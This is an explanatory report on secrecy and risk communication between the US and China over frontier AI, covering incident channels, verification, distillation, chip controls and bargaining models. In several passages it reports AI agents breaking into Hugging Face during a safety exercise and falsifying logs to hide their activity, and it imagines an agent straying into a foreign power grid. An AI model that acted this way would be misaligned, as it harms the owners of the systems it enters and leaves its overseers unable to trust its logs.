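# Secrecy and Risk Communication Between Rival AI Powers

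## What do AI rivals hide, and what might they tell each other?

The United States and China lead the world in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and each guards its own from the other. Much of this is competitive secrecy, which means withholding information about a technology to keep a lead over a rival or hide a weakness from it. But an accident with one country's systems can harm the other, so both governments have a reason for risk communication. This means telling a rival about a danger, an accident or an intention so that it does not misread events or come to harm. However, a useful warning often contains facts that the sender would rather keep secret.

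Suppose a company in one of the two countries runs an AI agent, a program that uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The agent enters the network of a power company in the other country. Engineers there find an intruder close to the systems that balance the grid and trace the traffic to a foreign data centre. Their government has hours to decide whether it faces sabotage, espionage or a malfunction. Officials in the agent's home country don't know either. They didn't order the intrusion, but a military unit or intelligence service might have done so without their knowledge, and the company has not contacted them.

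Specialists would call this a problem of attribution, which means establishing who caused an event and whether anyone ordered it. The traffic leads back to the company's servers whether the agent followed its instructions or strayed from them, so the traffic alone doesn't show which happened. If the agent strayed and its operators could not promptly stop it, the event was a loss of control.

Cases roughly like this have already happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither break-in was a conflict between the United States and China. But Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy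 at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely reason for one government to alert the other.

### What each side holds

What the two governments could tell each other that night depends on who has the information and how the listener could use it later.

| Information | Who holds it | What a rival could do with it |
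|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, on its own or rented servers | Run the model without limits or monitoring |
| Training methods | Researchers and engineers, in code, documents and memory | Build comparable models sooner and with less computing |
| Computing capacity | Data-centre owners and chip suppliers; governments in part | Estimate what the other side can train next; look for weak points in hardware and site security |
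| Test results | Developers and the public bodies that test with them | Learn what a model can do and where it fails |
| Security flaws | Developers, software makers, intelligence agencies | Break into a model, or into other systems, before anyone repairs them |
| Military uses | Armed forces and their contractors | Prepare countermeasures or feed the system false signals |
| Incidents | The operator and the victim, sometimes only one of them | Protect its own networks; also find a weakness or assign blame |

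Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research institute's study of how to protect weights from theft, treated them as the combined product of all the expensive inputs, namely computing, data and algorithmic improvements. Reported training costs at that time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but needs the model's architecture, which he might infer from the weights, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The files reach terabytes, so a company can watch for a copy being taken out. A rival can also gain part of a model's ability without stealing anything, through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

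Methods are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes techniques that are found in code, documents, messages between colleagues and people's heads, and that can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The paper also reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year from better algorithms alone. A rival that obtained several years of such improvements could save much of the time it took to find them. Even exchanges about safety therefore call for caution, since an engineer who explains how a team made its model safer may also reveal how the team made it more capable.

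Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of that overlap. This technique uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training, and it improved both safety and performance. The paper also describes four kinds of danger in cooperating with a rival. Joint work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

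The risk of exposing sensitive information is greatest when rivals share details of computing capacity and test results. An inspector counting the chips in a data centre may also learn a good deal about its hardware's vulnerabilities and its security systems. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers involve knowledge that governments classify for reasons that predate AI. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, a serious estimate of what an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A government would be very reluctant to give a competitor that knowledge.

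"Security flaws" can mean weaknesses in AI models themselves or flaws that a model discovers in somebody else's software. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists weaknesses of the first kind, giving as examples jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its restrictions) and data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from). It is a set of slides that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, presented at a workshop of the US standards institute. The second kind became a diplomatic matter in spring 2026 because of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people in industry and government regarded Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, banks and health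 systems. A government that learns of a flaw in somebody else's software can have it repaired or keep it for use against others, but warning the rival probably means giving up the second option.

Incidents come last in the table because they involve the other rows. A full account of the power-company break-in would name the model, the flaw it exploited and the safeguard that failed to stop it. All of that is capability disclosure, which means revealing, on purpose or not, what a state's or company's AI systems can do. A short account leaves most of it out. How much it can omit and still help the people who run the grid will differ from case to case.

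### Exchange, notification, verification and arms control

Talk of "AI cooperation" between Washington and Beijing conflates four activities that require sharing very different amounts of information. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American initiative that would restrict a capability. When the four activities are confused, a proposal for a telephone line can meet the same suspicion if it sounds like the first step towards a limit.

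**Routine exchange of safety practice** is the least demanding kind of communication. Officials, companies or researchers describe how they test models, what they count as an unacceptable risk, and how they organise an emergency response. Bucknall and colleagues judge shared protocols to be among the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on, because protocols mostly record what both sides already know. They caution that a very detailed protocol may reveal more than its drafters intended, and that states have used international standards to favour their own firms. In the power-company case, this exchange would have been little help on the night, but it would have helped months earlier, perhaps by giving both countries the same terms for an agent that leaves its assigned task.

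**Incident notification** is a prompt message from one government to another about a specific event that may cross borders or be misread. The sender has to reveal that something went wrong, roughly what kind of system was involved, what the incident may affect and whether the operators have contained it. The admission is embarrassing, but it need not include model weights, methods or test scores. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson and Koh from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would keep such messages voluntary and limit them to technical facts. Karson and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because companies report to regulators under rules, while neither of these governments answers to the other.

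Karson and Koh exclude attribution and intelligence sharing from the channel, and they would use other mechanisms for clearly hostile incidents traced to a state. This makes sense if the aim is to keep the channel from filling up with accusations, but the two governments in the hypothetical power-company case do not yet know which sort of incident they have. The channel could carry the facts that help them find out (when the agent started, what task it had, whether the company has shut it down), and each side would draw its own conclusion about intent.

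Specialists also disagree about how serious an event must be. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also told VOA that he expected the channel to focus on events that do grave damage to people or the economy, for example if an AI system knocked a hospital offline by accident. Triolo sets a much lower threshold of unauthorised access. By his test, the power company's government should be told at once. Under the stricter tests, the answer depends largely on whether an agent that has got in but not yet broken anything counts as a danger.

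Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to establish a channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as agreed rather than running, and listed it separately from an exchange of practices for testing models before release.

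Confidence-building measures are agreed practices that make conduct easier to interpret without limiting weapons. Notification is one such measure, and routine exchange is one in a looser sense. With both, the recipient must still decide how much to believe.

**Verification** means checking, by inspection, sensors or other evidence, that a rival's statement is true or that it is keeping an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish this from investigation, which would ask what data a model was trained on, whereas verification would confirm or refute the claim that it was trained on a named dataset. In principle, then, a state under verification reveals nothing beyond what it has already claimed. In practice, an inspector may learn much more, as the data-centre visit shows. Negotiators can limit what inspectors see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let its members fly over one another's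 territory only with certified sensors whose resolution was fixed in advance. AI has few equivalents so far, and some of the candidates, such as checks built into chips, may require each side to understand the other's hardware in depth. A rival that helps design a check might also leave itself a hidden way to cheat it.

For the power company, verification would mean having someone its government trusts examine the agent's instructions and records. Few AI developers would welcome such an inspection. Even then, the records might not be conclusive, given what the agents at Hugging Face did to the logs.

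**Arms control** limits what a state may build, possess or use. It usually demands the most disclosure, because a limit on quantity means little until each side declares how much it has, and a rival will want to check the declaration. A cap on the computing used to train a single model, for example, would require each side to disclose where its large data centres are and what they are doing. Some promises require less disclosure. In November 2024 the two countries agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that AI would stay out of nuclear command and control. This agreement is closer to arms control than to a hotline because it limits a military use. The leaders could announce it without opening any facilities to inspection, but that also leaves little evidence for checking whether the promise is being kept. A similar ban on AI attacks against power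 grids might well be worth having, but it would not help a government quickly determine whether someone had just broken it.

### What a government may not know

Private companies own most of the secrets in the table, although the hypothetical has so far treated them as belonging to governments. These companies build most frontier models and hold the weights, the methods, most of the test results and the first evidence of an accident. A foreign ministry that wants to warn its counterpart may therefore lack the information to do so.

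Both governments have some insight into what the companies are doing. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, and Karson and Koh describe it as the government's main point of contact with them. In China, the Cyberspace Administration runs security assessments before a model goes into service. Officials learn something about a model at release through these arrangements, but not what a particular customer's agent does months later.

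Before one government can warn the other about an AI agent that has gone astray, the agent's operator must notice the problem, judge it serious, and tell an authority that knows whom to call abroad. According to VOA, Triolo thinks each government would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two could then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Karson and Koh agree that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, and that poor visibility at home could itself cause confusion between the two governments. They would start building a channel between the governments anyway because, they argue, it will take time and the risks are growing quickly.

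Speed is another difficulty. The NIST slides describe incident reporting as happening within a set period after the event, and they warn against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This is reasonable advice for a regulator who wants an accurate record, but the power company's government needs a rough answer before morning.

The first useful message may come from the victim's government rather than go to it, as people usually imagine. That government detects an intrusion, calls its rival, and asks about an agent at a particular address. The rival's officials learn of the incident from the question and can then find the company. Even that would help, provided the officials have the technical staff to understand what they are told and the authority to make the company answer.

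## Why do governments and companies guard frontier AI so closely?

If the two governments in the power-company case had reached the agent's developer that night, its lawyers and security staff would probably have wanted to say very little. They would have needed to hide any software flaw until somebody repaired it, but a training method may be worth hiding for years.

### Leads, weights and copied answers

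The most obvious motive is to stay ahead. Anything that lets a rival skip an experiment helps it catch up sooner. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, criticises American policy but explains the commercial motive well. It puts the cost of a single frontier training run in the United States at billions or even tens of billions of dollars. If a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply, the company that paid full price earns a lower return, and its early spending puts it at a disadvantage.

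Governments also guard frontier AI for military reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said its 2022 and 2023 chip rules were needed to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". President Trump later ordered the armed forces to adopt frontier AI faster and to protect the models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

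Theft of the weights would be a developer's most damaging loss, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy, monitor what it does or stop the thief from training away its safeguards. Fear of theft also makes companies secretive about details that would help a thief but not a rival training its own model, such as which site stores the weights, which employees can access them and how large a download triggers an alarm. An honest account of a break-in would reveal many of these details.

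Distillation has become a bitter dispute because it lets rivals copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, even when its weights are secret. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation campaigns and promising to help American companies resist them. A day earlier a House committee had advanced a bill that would give the government 180 days to identify the distillers, create a public list of them and allow the president to freeze their assets. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) defends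 keeping the asset freezes optional so that the president can use them in bargaining.

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency went further on 8 September, accusing six Chinese companies and calling distillation the "critical core" of such companies' model development. Some American researchers, including the OpenAI executive Dean Ball, think distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but doesn't chiefly explain their recent advances, according to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*. Kratsios himself conceded, in remarks quoted by Asia Times, that models built this way do not match the full performance of the original. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, however, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments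 into mainstream industry with Beijing's encouragement. Distillation is clearly widespread and useful, but it is hard to tell from outside how much any one laboratory owes to it.

China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that developers everywhere use distillation, that the technique is neutral and that the American charge reflects a double standard. It promised countermeasures if Washington used the charge as a pretext to act against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Fudan scholars add that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained well-known models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

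These points about distillation are fair, and some legal specialists doubt that a model's answers count as intellectual property at all. The American complaint about access is stronger, because Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies from using Claude and the distillers allegedly used false accounts to get around them. An American official told Reuters that when US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitment.

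A company that explains how it recognises distillers also shows them what to avoid. American developers have begun to share signs of distillation with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, though Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting the exchange.

### Computing power

The United States has tried since October 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended its controls beyond China with the AI Diffusion Rule. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, 2025) explains that the rule sorted countries into close partners, embargoed countries and a middle group with national quotas. The rule also placed model weights under export control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip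 to China in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in December agreed to sales of the more powerful H200.

American rules required a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned in a third country. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

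BIS moved to close the gap on 16 November 2026 with a rule that took effect three days later. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives that amount as the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. It adds licence requirements, with some exceptions, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner begins renting them to restricted customers, according to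 The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The same rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, and with it the unused control on model weights.

Export controls on chips make both sides more secretive. American officials who revealed what they know about smuggling would show smugglers which routes they watch. Chinese companies have at least as good a reason to conceal how much computing power they have and where they rent it, because Washington may restrict any supply it learns about. A data centre now counts as suspect if it can't or won't tell its chip supplier enough about its customers, so operators must collect information those customers would rather not share.

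### Unrepaired flaws and the limits on Mythos

In principle, the details of a security flaw should stay secret only until operators have installed a fix, by which point most of the danger has passed. Publishing them earlier helps any attacker who reads them exploit the flaw, including against the publisher's own country.

Claude Mythos strained this arrangement because the secret was now a tool for finding many flaws rather than a single flaw. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and ruled out a public release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it began helping selected organisations strengthen their defences first. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy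 and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Chinese users of common software would still benefit when its maker released a fix, but Chinese banks and the agencies that protect China's power grid could not use Mythos to search their own systems.

The American government then added its own restrictions to the company's. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of American export law to restrict AI models rather than chips.

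The government began easing the order within weeks. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to certain "trusted" American organisations from 28 June, and on 30 June Anthropic said that the department had lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter, quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, that neither model needed an export licence any longer. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

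Yet MacCarthy and Schonander wrote two weeks later that the government was still restricting Mythos 5 to approved American users. The accounts conflict, though both could be accurate if an understanding about releases had replaced the licence requirement. OpenAI accepted a similar limit when it held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

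Governments and companies sometimes keep quiet to hide their own weaknesses. This motive is harder to document, because a well-hidden weakness leaves no record. A developer that reports an AI agent's escape admits to customers and regulators that its safeguards failed. A government that is behind may fear that its rival will press harder after learning how far behind it is.

In one small American case that came to light, the coding company Cursor promoted its new model, Composer 2, as "frontier-level" in March 2026 and published a report on how it had trained it. Developers then noticed an internal name in the software's responses that led back to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a Cursor co-founder admitted that Composer 2 was built on it. The Fudan scholars treat this as proof that Americans copy too. Moonshot had published Kimi for others to build on, so the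 case is not closely comparable to the use of false accounts, but it does show a company keeping quiet about its dependence on a foreign rival.

A Chinese laboratory would risk more by describing how it used answers from American models. The account would conflict with Beijing's claims of self-reliance and could serve as evidence for sanctions.

### What China keeps at home

Many of China's protections apply to people and information. The revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, covers secrets in science and technology, and people with access to state secrets need approval to travel abroad. The law also protects "work secrets", a looser category of information that isn't a state secret but could do harm if leaked. An engineer may not know whether a test result or an accident belongs in either category, so it is safest to say nothing until someone senior decides. American law creates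 some of the same caution, since showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States.

Governments also worry about travel by people without formal clearance. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal how far China had progressed, or that the Americans might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. The fear of detention had a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of a Huawei executive at American request.

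China's data rules also limit what companies can share with other countries. Companies must pass an official security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and under the Data Security Law of 2021 they need permission before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. The logs of a serious AI incident could well fall under these rules.

China also licenses exports of technology in which its companies are strong. In 2020 it added content recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. On 30 November 2026 it announced that exports of advanced legged and wheel-legged robots, along with their joints, software and related technology, would need licences from 29 December. The rules cover machines that meet thresholds such as a speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour or stable operation below minus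 30 degrees, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). The commerce ministry cited military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. China had supplied 97 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first three quarters of the year. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the measure a tit-for-tat response to American restrictions on foreign robots in July.

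### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Despite all this, almost all of China's models have open weights, which means anyone can download and run them. American companies guard their weights more closely than anything else. MacCarthy and Schonander explain the Chinese approach as a way to embed Chinese models widely in technology at home and abroad. A company whose model is not the best in the world has less to lose by publishing it, and it can win users who want a cheap model that they can adapt and keep on their own machines. Fudan counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 from Meta's Llama.

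The chip controls probably strengthen the case for openness. Foreign customers who run a Chinese model themselves do not use up China's scarce chips. Outside programmers can also adapt the model to Chinese hardware. For example, one open-source project now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei processors, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026).

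Publishing a model's weights discloses only part of a developer's capabilities. Rivals can test the model, examine its internals and retrain it, and technical papers often describe its design. But the weights don't reveal what data the developer used, which experiments failed, how much computing power it has, what the armed forces do with the model or whether the company is running a stronger one internally. They also don't establish how much of the training relied on distillation.

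Developers that release their models openly also have less to report, because users can change downloaded copies without the developer's knowledge and the developer has no record of what those copies do. If the agent in the power grid ran on such a copy, the developer might first learn of the break-in from the news.

### Is the protection justified?

One good reason for secrecy is that a government can release information later but cannot take it back. If officials are unsure whether a method would help a rival's army, waiting is usually the less harmful mistake. Just Security argues that abilities extracted from American models pass through China's commercial laboratories into its military and intelligence systems, without the original safeguards. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* relayed a report of such use. A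 tool that finds flaws in hospital software should also reach the people who repair the software before the people who attack it, whichever country they live in.

The controls also seem to be having an effect, at least for now. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time", citing the cost of large training clusters. Other Chinese analysts in the same report expected the restrictions to speed up China's move to domestic chips, which would weaken American leverage later.

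The case for secrecy is strongest for weights, training methods and unrepaired flaws, and much weaker for the bare fact that a system has malfunctioned and may be inside someone else's network. MacCarthy and Schonander report that even Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls, says escalating them need not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

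### The same measures from the other capital

Beijing sees the chip rules as an attempt to hold China back. The foreign ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and an unjustified suppression of China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, described it in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* as part of a policy of "technological containment", driven partly by rivalry between American departments. This view has some weight because the rule's threshold, a cluster of 750 H100s, is tiny beside the clusters that train frontier models. The licence requirement will therefore affect many ordinary businesses as well as military suppliers. An American official would answer that a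 higher threshold would encourage Chinese companies to split their work among many smaller sites.

A rival could be equally suspicious of the limits on Mythos. An American company had a tool for finding flaws in software used around the world, and the US government helped decide who could have it. Anthropic said the limits would give defenders a head start, but a Chinese security official could reasonably wonder whether American intelligence agencies were also getting a head start.

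American officials are just as suspicious of China's measures. On the day Beijing announced its robot licences, several US agencies warned that China was trying to stop American companies from finding other suppliers. American officials see China's travel advice and broad secrecy laws as signs that a Chinese laboratory cannot speak freely even when it wants to, and they may see open weights as a bid to make the world depend on Chinese technology. Beijing would describe the travel advice and secrecy laws as ordinary precautions against a hostile power, and the release of open weights as generosity.

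These readings also make assurances harder to believe in talks about safety. MacCarthy and Schonander think the security of open models is a sensible subject for technical exchange, since nobody knows how to keep safeguards in place once users can alter a model. But they warn that if American officials used the talks to press China to restrict those models, Beijing would see this as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry.

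## Why does secrecy make a rival's assurances hard to believe?

Each government could describe its precautions honestly and still alarm the other. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. The article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes a spiral in which states that want only security end up competing and spoil their political relations. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive, as long as each is unsure about the other.

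In the best-known account of the dilemma, *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that states cooperate more readily when they would lose little by being exploited, when both gain a lot from cooperating, and when each expects the other to cooperate. The dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. With AI, these preparations are hard to tell apart. A model like Mythos finds software flaws for whoever runs it, so a government that wants to fix flaws in its own power grid would seek the same tool as one that wants to break into another country's.

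*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rivals often cannot solve the problem of secrecy by telling each other what they have and what they intend. Fearon was trying to explain why countries fight when war destroys things that both sides value. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a country that has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Both sides would be better off if that country took roughly 80 per cent of what was in dispute without a war.

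Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might miss such a bargain. First, they have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. A weak state gains by looking strong, while a strong one may hide a weapon so that its rival can't learn to counter it. Second, a state may be unable to make a believable promise to keep the bargain later.

Powell (2006) describes the first problem as a trade-off between risk and return. A state that offers more to a rival of unknown strength is more likely to avoid war, but it may give away more than it needed to.

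### What a denial is worth

In the power-company case, the private information is whether anyone ordered the intrusion. Suppose the victim's government thinks there is an even chance that its rival did. When it asks, the rival's foreign ministry replies, "It was not us." A guilty government would say the same thing as an innocent one. The ministry might also believe its own denial and be wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows why the denial doesn't reduce suspicion. The victim's government starts with the odds that its rival is guilty, here 1 to 1. It multiplies them by the probability of the evidence if the rival is guilty, divided by the probability if the rival is innocent. A guilty rival and an innocent one would both issue the denial, so the multiplier is 1 and the suspicion stays at 50 per cent. If the rival then hands over the agent's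 logs, and such logs are nine times likelier to come from an innocent government than a guilty one, the odds of guilt fall to 1 to 9 and the suspicion to 10 per cent.

The table extends the example with invented numbers.

| What the suspected government does | Chance of this if guilty | Chance of this if innocent | Suspicion afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
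| Shows logs that are hard to forge | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Shows logs that a guilty government could often forge | 45% | 90% | 33% |
| Refuses to show logs, when innocent governments seldom refuse | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Refuses to show logs, when innocent governments often refuse | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Forgery is a realistic worry because the agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify logs without any government's help. But an innocent government may have good reasons to refuse to share its logs, such as trade secrets in them or laws against sending them abroad. If innocent governments often refuse for such reasons, a refusal should raise a victim's suspicion only from 50 to 60 per cent, but a victim that doesn't appreciate those reasons will raise it to 90 per cent.

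Earlier mistrust makes these problems worse. A government that began 80 per cent sure of its rival's guilt would still be 31 per cent sure after seeing the same logs that lowered the first government's estimate to 10 per cent.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Rivals negotiating limits on weapons face a similar problem, which scholars have studied more thoroughly. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to such limits, even though arms races cost so much, because monitoring good enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack or loss of advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they consider this incomplete because it doesn't explain why a state wouldn't prove its honesty by letting the other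 side inspect.

In their mathematical model, two states, a monitor and a monitored state, divide something worth 1 in every period. The monitor begins each period by either starting a conflict or offering a division. Conflict can mean war, sanctions or an arms build-up by the monitor. The monitored state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then chooses whether to invest secretly in weapons.

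If an investment succeeds, both sides know at once and the newly armed state can demand a larger share. If it fails, the monitor has some chance of detecting the attempt. That chance is low when the monitor relies on its own spies and satellites, and higher when the other side admits inspectors.

The monitor in this model never mistakes an honest state for a cheat. Coe and Vaynman say that occasional false alarms would make little difference, but that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because an honest state might face punishment anyway. AI incidents could produce many false alarms, since an agent that disobeys its orders can look just like one following them.

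Without a deal, the monitored state in Coe and Vaynman's model stays closed and tries to arm. It stays closed because whatever an inspector learned would help the monitor in a conflict. As they point out in their online appendix, it isn't trying to conceal its arming, since everybody expects it to arm. So even in this model, secrecy is poor evidence of a hidden weapon.

In a deal, the monitored state gives up arming in return for a better share. Proposition 3 of the paper gives two conditions that a deal with inspections must meet. The table lists the quantities involved, with invented example values. It uses simpler letters than the paper does for the values of conflict.

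| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Present worth of a payoff of 1 in the next period | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost of one attempt | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance of detecting an attempt that has not succeeded | 0.2 unaided, more with inspections |
| M | Monitor's value from conflict while the other side is open | 6, plus whatever openness adds |
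| P | Monitored state's value if the monitor catches and punishes it | 3, minus whatever openness costs |
| Q | Monitored state's value if there is no deal | 3 |
| N | Monitored state's value once newly armed | 9 |
| S | Total value, minus what the two sides would get under punishment | 1 |

The first condition deals with secret cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(N − P)

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from becoming armed minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating is exposed and the reward is lost. Cheating is exposed if the monitor detects it or the weapons programme succeeds. This condition sets a minimum for τ, the chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman call it the transparency requirement.

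The second condition deals with exposure:

1 + δM − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)Q] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is everything the two states will ever have to divide, which comes to 10 in the example. The left-hand side is the current period's 1 plus what each state could get by breaking the deal openly. The monitor could start a conflict while its rival is still open, which is worth M, and the monitored state could expel the inspectors and arm. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can keep both states in the deal. Since M grows as inspectors learn more, this condition sets a maximum for openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement.

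With the example's numbers, the two states fight if they reach no deal. Conflict gives the monitor 6 and the monitored state 3, and destroys the remaining 1. Suppose first that inspectors learn nothing of military use. The temptation to cheat is then 0.44, and a detection chance of at least 0.43 outweighs it. Without inspections, the monitor's chance of detecting cheating is only 0.2, so the two states need inspections, and nothing prevents them from agreeing on inspections.

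Now suppose openness weakens the monitored state militarily, so that each increase in the chance of detection moves an equal amount of conflict value from that state to the monitor (a slope of 1). The minimum chance of detection needed for a deal rises slightly to 0.46, because a stronger monitor requires a larger share and has less left over to reward compliance. The security requirement caps detection at 0.71, so any level between about 0.46 and 0.71 supports a deal.

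At a slope of 4, the same inspections reveal four times as much of military value. The deal now needs a detection chance of at least 0.62, but the monitored state can safely allow at most 0.33, so no detection chance works. With these numbers, a deal becomes impossible once the slope passes about 1.77.

The minimum chance of detection is well short of certainty. At a detection chance of 0.46, a state that cheated in every period would still have about a one-in-five chance of arming itself before being caught. The deal holds anyway because cheating isn't worth the risk. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing militarily useful, some level of monitoring would support a deal however strong the temptation to cheat.

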